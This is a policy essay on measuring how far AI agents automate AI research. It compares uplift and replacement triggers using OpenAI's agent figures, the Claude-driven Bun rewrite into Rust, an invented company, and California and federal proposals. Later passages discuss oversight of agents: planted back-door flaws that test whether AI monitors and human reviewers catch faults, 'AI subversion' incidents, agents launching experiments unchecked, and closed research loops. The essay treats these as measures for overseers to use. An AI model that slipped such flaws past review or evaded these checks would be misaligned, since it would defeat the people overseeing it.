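At peak times, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running, and by mid-October more than a tenth had at least sixteen, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Spread evenly over 24 hours, 5.7 workdays amounts to fewer than two agents running at any moment. OpenAI said in September that its counts of simultaneous agents used each person's daily peak and included subagents, which an agent starts on its own to divide up the work. A researcher who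 gives one instruction to one agent, which then starts three others, would count as running four.

In October, the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of agents a day at list prices, nearly ten times as much as the median researcher. An average like 5.7 may therefore describe few people well.

Both companies' measures show more clearly that work has changed than who now does it. OpenAI used Epoch's task list to sort what its agents produced. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were also monitoring training runs and giving technical help much more often, though they did very little high-level planning. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. When agents give this help instead of engineers, they replace the engineers in that task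 and uplift the researchers.

Ideas can be just as hard to attribute. Infobae reported that one OpenAI researcher told the company that the main idea behind a piece of work on GPT-6.2 Astra was his own, but that it only began to work well after Codex suggested a change.

### A million lines in eleven days

Supporters of either definition could claim the May 2026 rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, as their best example. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks, so Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of those mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude did this in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral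 witness.

He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Within about two minutes, the agents were disrupting one another's work with commands that set aside or undid changes, so he had Claude forbid those commands. When the work then went too slowly, he divided it among four groups of 16 agents.

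One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewing agents saw only the changes and had instructions to assume the changes were wrong. Sumner used about 50 workflows, running at most four at once. Each was a repeating set of instructions for many agents. He spent most of the 11 days reading their output for problems. When he found one, he had Claude change the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. He merged the result once it passed all of Bun's tests on every platform.

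Willison (2026) found evidence that Anthropic uses the Rust port of Bun. His copy of Claude Code, the company's coding product, contained a version of Bun newer than the latest official release, which fits Sumner's statement that Claude Code had been running on the port since June.

The case for calling this replacement is that agents wrote the code and other agents reviewed it. The change added just over a million lines, which would take one person about a year of full-time work to read at 500 lines an hour, so no human reviewer could have checked them all in 11 days. The project would also fall within most cost limits. Sumner puts the bill at around $165,000 at list prices and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

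Yet the rewrite would fail a strict test. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* stressed that it took much more than typing in a request. Sumner chose the strategy, stepped in when the agents got in each other's way and decided when to merge. On Epoch's scale this looks like AL4, with some early work closer to AL3.

The uplift is very large but hard to measure precisely. Three engineers working 230 days each would work 690 days in total. If Sumner worked 11 ordinary days, his uplift was a factor of about 63, and if he worked 12 hours a day, it was 42. Comparing elapsed time instead, a calendar year against 11 days, gives 33. The port also introduced 19 known regressions (features that stopped working). The team has since fixed them all and dealt with the findings of 11 rounds of security review by Claude. If this took another 40 days of human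 work, the figure of 63 would fall to about 14.

All these figures compare the port with work that Bun's team would not have done. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the old bugs forever. The figures therefore measure uplift on new tasks, which tends to exceed uplift in value. The port was worth less to the team than three engineer-years, or they might have spent that time on it.

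The Bun translation also gives a rough idea of how much work an agent does in a workday. If 64 agents had run without a break for 11 days, they would have logged about 2,100 agent workdays to do 690 days of engineering, or at most about three agent workdays for each engineer's day. This is probably close to the best case, because agents inventing a new training method have no exact model to copy and no comparable test suite. The translation had both, and the suite's more than a million checks didn't depend on the language Bun was written in.

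### Eleven tasks a day

An invented engineer makes the disagreement easier to measure. Each of her tasks used to take a full day, or 480 minutes. Now she spends ten minutes briefing an agent and ten reviewing its work. In 40% of cases the agent gets stuck or makes a serious mistake, and she spends another 60 minutes rescuing it. Her average time per task is:

20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 minutes

Her uplift is 480 / 44, or about 11. The share of tasks the agent does without help depends on what counts as help. It is 60% if only rescues count, and zero if briefing and review count too.

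Neither answer is obviously wrong. Human employees also get instructions and have their work reviewed, and nobody says that they can't do their jobs alone. But a briefing can contain the hardest part of the work. "Make this script faster" leaves the agent to find the problem, while someone who writes "this script is slow because it reads the same file twice" has already found it. Even the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete on their own start with a researcher's briefing.

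It also matters whether the agent needed the help or just received it. A version of METR's fixed-task pilot with an added group of agents working alone could show which.

The engineer's company can also change her uplift without changing the model. If she stops reviewing, her time falls to 34 minutes and her uplift rises to about 14. If she kept reviewing but had a better model that needed half as many rescues, her uplift would rise to 15. A regulator who saw only the uplift figure could hardly tell whether the AI had improved or the company had become less careful.

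That assumes she still notices every failure. If half of them came to light only in review, dropping it would also halve the number of rescues, and both scores would improve further:

| Situation | Human minutes per task | Uplift | Tasks with no rescue or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing, review and rescues | 44 | 10.9 | 60% |
| Better model, half as many rescues | 32 | 15.0 | 80% |
| Same model, no review, all failures noticed | 34 | 14.1 | 60% |
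| Same model, no review, half the failures missed | 22 | 21.8 | 80% |
| The same, counting three hours to repair each missed failure | 58 | 8.3 | 60% |

If half the failures go unnoticed, the company seems to have doubled its uplift and made its agents more independent. But when someone has to repair those failures later, the real uplift is lower than before. A measurement that stops when the engineer finishes the task will leave out the repairs, especially if another team does them. A trigger would need a fixed standard of review, or a waiting period long enough for faults to appear.

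Selective delegation can move the two scores in opposite directions. Suppose the engineer has ten tasks and at first gives agents only the five that suit them. Those five take 220 minutes and the five she does by hand take 2,400, so her overall uplift is only 1.8. The agents need no rescue in three of their five tasks, or 60%. Later she delegates the other five too, and every one needs a rescue. These take 80 minutes each, so all ten tasks now take 620 minutes. Her uplift rises to 7.7, but the share of agents' tasks that need no rescue falls to 30%.

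An official watching only the second score would conclude that the agents were getting worse, although they were now involved in twice as many tasks. Counting every task the company does, including those it never delegates, would avoid this particular mistake, because agents complete three out of ten of all tasks without a rescue both before and after.

### Agents waiting for people

The engineer has time to brief, review and rescue only about 11 tasks in an eight-hour day. If an agent needs an hour of running time per task and she keeps seven agents open, they run for 11 of their combined 56 hours and are idle about 80% of the time. The example is invented, but Anthropic has reported the same proportion of idle time for its Claude sessions.

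More agents or faster ones would wait longer for her. Her output rises only if each task takes less of her time, so the company has a strong reason to cut briefing and review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint inside Anthropic.

If the engineer's seven agents never had to wait for her, they would get through 56 tasks a day instead of 11. At the same failure rate, about 34 would be good and 22 faulty. If the company had tests as thorough as Bun's, it could find most of the faulty ones automatically and get much more good work done without her. Without such tests, it would still have three times as much good work as before, but no way to tell it from the faulty work.

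## How could a government combine the two in one trigger?

An uplift trigger can go off when little has changed, and a replacement trigger may not go off until most of the change is over. A government could choose one trigger and accept its fault, act when either trigger goes off, or use each trigger for a different purpose. Following one company through a year is the easiest way to see how these options differ.

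### One company over four quarters

The company is invented. Its researchers used to spend half their time coding, and its computing power stays the same all year. The overall speed-up comes from Greenblatt's formula with his central exponents.

| Quarter | Researcher uplift | Overall speed-up | Coding done with no human | Progress since the start, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
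| First | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0% | 3.7 |
| Second | 2.5 | 1.66 | 5% | 8.7 |
| Third | 3.5 | 1.99 | 20% | 14.7 |
| Fourth | 6 | 2.68 | 95% | 22.7 |

An uplift trigger set at 2.5 fires in the second quarter. A trigger set at a doubled pace and a replacement trigger set at 90% of coding both fire in the fourth. Between the end of the second quarter and the end of the fourth, the company makes 14 months' worth of progress in six months.

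In the third quarter, the pace falls a hundredth short of double, a gap too small to measure, so the doubled-pace trigger doesn't fire. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic ran from about a fifth below its central figure to almost half above it. With the same margins here, a rule based on the top of the interval would fire in the second quarter, while one based on the central estimate or the bottom would fire in the fourth. The timing also depends on the exponents. With Greenblatt's higher weight for labour, the pace doubles in the third quarter, and with his lower one it doesn't double all year.

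### Replacement only

A government that relies on a replacement trigger gets no warning until the company has fitted nearly two years of progress into one.

The trigger can also fire when progress has barely sped up. Agents might take over 95% of the coding at a company whose researchers spend most of the week waiting for experiments. Counting tasks instead of hours makes such false alarms more likely. If 900 of every 1,000 coding tasks are one-line fixes, agents that can do only those will complete 90% of tasks while people still write everything difficult.

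The company could stay below the threshold with little effort. Suppose its agents complete 950 coding tasks a day without help in the fourth quarter. One employee could approve them all in just under eight hours, spending 30 seconds on each. The share of coding done with no human would fall from 95% to zero, and research would continue at almost the same speed.

### Uplift only

The uplift trigger fires when people still take part in 95% of the coding, which leaves time to act. But the uplift measurement may be unreliable. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their uplift by about half. A staff survey with the same error would give 2.25 in the first quarter, close to the threshold, and if a company's true uplift settled at 1.7, its survey results would stay above the threshold indefinitely.

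An examiner could also understate uplift by timing the company's engineers on a fixed list of jobs from before AI. If all of the company's gains come from coding, the readings under the Cobb-Douglas model would be about 1.4, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 over the four quarters. The trigger would never fire, even as agents took over the coding. A moving baseline has a similar effect, because the company's uplift over the previous quarter's AI peaks at about 1.7.

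A company could therefore stay below 2.5 by arguing for the older task list or the newer baseline. It could also restrict its best model to a small group. If 50 researchers out of 1,000 had an uplift of 20 and everyone else had 1.5, the average would be 2.4 and the median 1.5.

Even a perfect uplift trigger would not distinguish the second quarter from the fourth, because it fires once and stays on while the share of coding that involves a person drops from 95% to 5%. Adding a second threshold at an uplift of 6 would not fully solve this, because another company might reach 6 while people still check every change.

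### Either one suffices

If crossing either threshold sets off the trigger, a company that wants to avoid it has to keep both figures down. The employee who approves 950 tasks a day lowers the replacement share but does not hide the uplift.

The government would also miss fewer real accelerations if it acted when either trigger went off. If each trigger had a one-in-five chance of missing an acceleration, and their errors were unrelated, both would miss it only one time in 25. However, there would be more false alarms. Two triggers that each went off wrongly once every ten years would together produce a false alarm about once every five years. Some of the errors would coincide because both figures depend on the same company's records, so adding a second trigger would catch fewer extra accelerations than this calculation suggests.

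The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 and quoted by IFP, comes close to this design. It would require reports on internal models, including any model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The bill's wording gives no number for "materially", so the invented company could argue about whether 1.25 in the first quarter counts. The phrase "when unprompted" may matter more. A coding assistant normally acts because an engineer has asked it to, so a strict reading would exclude most of the uplift in the first three quarters and make this apparent either-one trigger work much like a replacement trigger.

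The main weakness of the design is that both thresholds trigger the same duties. At the invented company, the duties start in the second quarter, and nothing changes when agents pass 90% in the fourth. Heavy duties might therefore take effect because of a survey error in the uplift reading, while light duties would stay light even when people do almost none of the coding.

### Two stages

The remaining option is to attach different duties to each threshold. An uplift of 2.5 would trigger regular reporting and an outside review, while unaided coding of 90% would trigger stronger measures, such as reserving certain decisions for people. Pistillo and colleagues give large training runs and internal deployments as examples. They note that Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for some decisions but has not said which.

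At the invented company, the first stage begins after the second quarter and the second stage after the fourth. A false alarm at the first stage creates some paperwork and takes some of reviewers' time, so the government can set that threshold low. A false alarm at the second stage is still burdensome, which is a reason to weight coding tasks by the hours they would take a person.

The six months between the stages are little use if the government measures only once a quarter. It would see 20% of coding done without a human in one report and 95% in the next. If the share rose steadily, monthly figures would have shown 45% and then 70%. The first stage should therefore require measurement that is more frequent as well as more extensive.

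It should also require a breakdown by team. The 20% in the third quarter could mean that agents do a fifth of the coding in every team, or all of it in a fifth of the teams. Pistillo and colleagues warn that company-wide shares can conceal closed loops, lines of research in which agents lead every task even though people remain involved in most of the company's work. If the team that makes training more efficient worked this way, each improvement might already be helping agents produce the next one a quarter before the second stage began.

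The approval trick still works against the second threshold unless somebody tests the approvals. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, among the agents' work and recording how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. Apollo wants these tests to measure oversight, but they would also show whether approvals reflect real checking. If the employee with 30 seconds per task lets nearly every planted flaw through, the government could count those tasks as done without a human. The results would probably make the company's oversight look slightly better than it is, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

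A company could also reach a dangerous speed with people involved in every task. To cover this case, the rule could also move a company into the second stage if its pace doubles. This wouldn't change the result for the invented company, which crosses both thresholds in the fourth quarter, but it would for a company where AI assistants tripled the pace and agents did almost no coding alone.

The stronger measures would have to apply to all of the company's research. On 7 August, OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on Astra because of its possible cyber capabilities. OpenAI reported that in the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Those restrictions were unrelated to a research trigger, but they suggest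 that if a government restricted only the model that set one off, researchers would move much of their work to the next best model.

If a staged trigger counts the replacement threshold only after the uplift threshold has fired, a bad uplift measure disables both, which can't happen in the either-one design. If uplift were measured on the old task list, the invented company would never enter the first stage, so it would never have to report how much coding its agents did alone. The replacement threshold therefore has to be able to fire by itself, and the government needs some basic figures from every leading company before either threshold fires.

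### Who would supply the figures?

In 2026, researchers, a company and a state government all proposed collecting such figures. California's proposal, one of the latest, is in a report by the state's Government Operations Agency on strengthening its AI safety laws. Governor Gavin Newsom released the report on 18 November.

| Proposal | Figures relevant to a trigger | Trigger it would serve | Status in November 2026 |
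|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Tests of AI on research tasks, staff surveys, researchers' use of time | Both | Recommendation to companies, governments and third parties |
| Pistillo and colleagues | Automation level of each type of task, results of planted-flaw tests | Replacement | Recommendation to the federal government |
| California Government Operations Agency | Automation levels, computing power used to automate AI development | Mostly replacement | Needs approval by the state legislature |
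| IFP | How often people intervene in each type of task, rates of progress and their causes | Both | Proposed as voluntary disclosure |
| Epoch AI | A common list of research tasks, with automation grades | Both | In voluntary use at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Public tracking of progress towards recursive self-improvement | Both | OpenAI publishes its own figures, with no legal duty to do so |

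No legislature has made any of these proposals mandatory. IFP found that California's and New York's frontier AI laws don't require disclosures specific to automated research. Pistillo and colleagues found much the same for the wider set of existing and proposed rules.

### Figures for the first stage

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, and they name four promising metrics for them: AI's use in high-stakes decisions, incidents of AI subversion, the distribution of computing power, and capital's share of R&D spending. A government could not run either trigger with these four alone, because none of them measures how much faster people work or what share of coding agents finish alone. Capital's share, for instance, rises when a company buys chips for experiments, whether or not agents do any of the work.

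The metrics Chan and colleagues suggest for companies are more useful here. They include staff surveys and randomised comparisons of people and AI, and the paper recommends using them to compare safety research with research that makes models more capable. This comparison would belong in a first-stage review. If uplift were 3 among engineers building the next model and 1.5 among those testing whether it is safe, a company-wide average would not show that the testers were falling behind.

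The paper also suggests that governments might collect some figures as industry-wide totals to protect commercial secrets. Such totals would not work for a trigger, because they can hide one company's rapid progress. If four companies have an uplift of 1.5 and a fifth has an uplift of 6, the average is 2.4, so the government would see no reason to act just as one company reached the fourth quarter of the example.

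IFP wants companies to publish much more, including how their internal models compare with their public ones and how much of their progress comes from better data, better algorithms or more training. It considers the commercial and geopolitical objections manageable, but it does not recommend requiring any of these disclosures by law. Instead, it hopes employees will press their leaders to publish and industry bodies will restore older norms of openness. It would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how models should behave.

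Voluntary publication is a poor basis for a trigger, because a company that sees itself approaching the threshold can stop publishing. This problem also affects IFP's own plan, in which a federal centre would draw up risk thresholds for automated research. Crossing one would prompt the government and companies to consider moving people and chips into safety research, defences against AI's harms and the wider use of existing AI. Someone would need a company's figures to know that it had crossed a threshold.

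OpenAI has asked for more regulation on this point than the think tank has. In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). That month it also called for mandatory national regulation that would include shared measures of this progress. The research report doesn't name a level of progress that should prompt action, so it supports a reporting requirement more than a trigger. OpenAI would also benefit if the shared measures resembled the ones it already collects, such as experiments per researcher and agents' success rates. A government should choose measures for what they show about the pace of progress, even if no company tracks them yet.

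### Figures for the second stage

Apollo's proposed standard contains no measure of uplift. Pistillo and colleagues focus on review and decision-making because they think agents will soon do nearly all execution. They reject counts of code and agent workdays because these measure quantity and are already losing their meaning. At the invented company, their standard would not set off a first-stage alarm based on uplift. By the fourth quarter it would be very informative, because it tests whether the people still involved are making any difference.

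One of its measures would have companies report how much computing power agents may use on experiments without asking anyone. This would help with a problem that a coding trigger cannot detect. An agent that can launch its own experiments on thousands of chips has much more control over the direction of research than one that only writes the code for experiments people choose, yet the share of coding done with no human could be 95% in both cases.

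California's recommendations include both early disclosure and a much stronger power to limit the use of AI to design AI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the agency recommended compulsory reporting similar to the automation levels that Anthropic has published. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes the stronger power as one to cap recursive self-improvement, which it defines as a model designing its own successor without human input.

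This is close to a staged design, with disclosure first and then a cap tied to replacement. But none of the recommendations CalMatters lists would measure uplift, so they would not identify the second quarter of the example. Computing power is an unreliable substitute for measuring uplift because more efficient agents need less of it for the same work.

California's plan is stronger on verification. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the recommendations would require licensed independent verifiers to give state regulators unredacted findings. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which contained redactions, shows why this matters. Pistillo and colleagues also note that a planned check of how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped from the assessment midway. CalMatters reports that the state may also consider assigning auditors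 itself instead of letting companies choose them. METR's Rif Saurous had told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

### The same tasks for both thresholds

Uplift and replacement figures are hard to combine if they cover different work. A company might report uplift for all its researchers but report the AI's unaided success only on its software engineers' work. A government could not then tell whether the two measures were rising or falling together.

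Epoch AI's task list could avoid this problem. It divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A coding trigger would mostly cover the building tasks, along with some of the running tasks. Denain, Kwon and Ho suggest using the list to survey researchers about the uplift they get on each task, and to sort logs of what people ask AI to do. A government could then record how many hours each task used to take, the uplift, and the share that agents complete alone. It could base both thresholds on this data and use it to identify a closed loop, which would be a group of related tasks that involve no people.

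The list would need regular revision. Its grades are subjective, as Epoch acknowledges, and some tasks may disappear altogether. For example, people write memos to summarise their results for colleagues, but agents might share results differently. If a company stopped writing memos and the government kept the task on the list as work that only people do, the company would look less automated than it was. Epoch also cautions that future AI might make progress by routes that do not resemble human research, which a list based on human work would miss.

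Someone must also decide how much each task counts. Weighting tasks by the hours people used to spend on them is simple, but then a minor task that once took all week counts for more than a five-minute decision about which experiment gets the chips. Epoch points out that a useful index would require knowing which tasks AI must take over before progress speeds up sharply, and nobody knows that yet.
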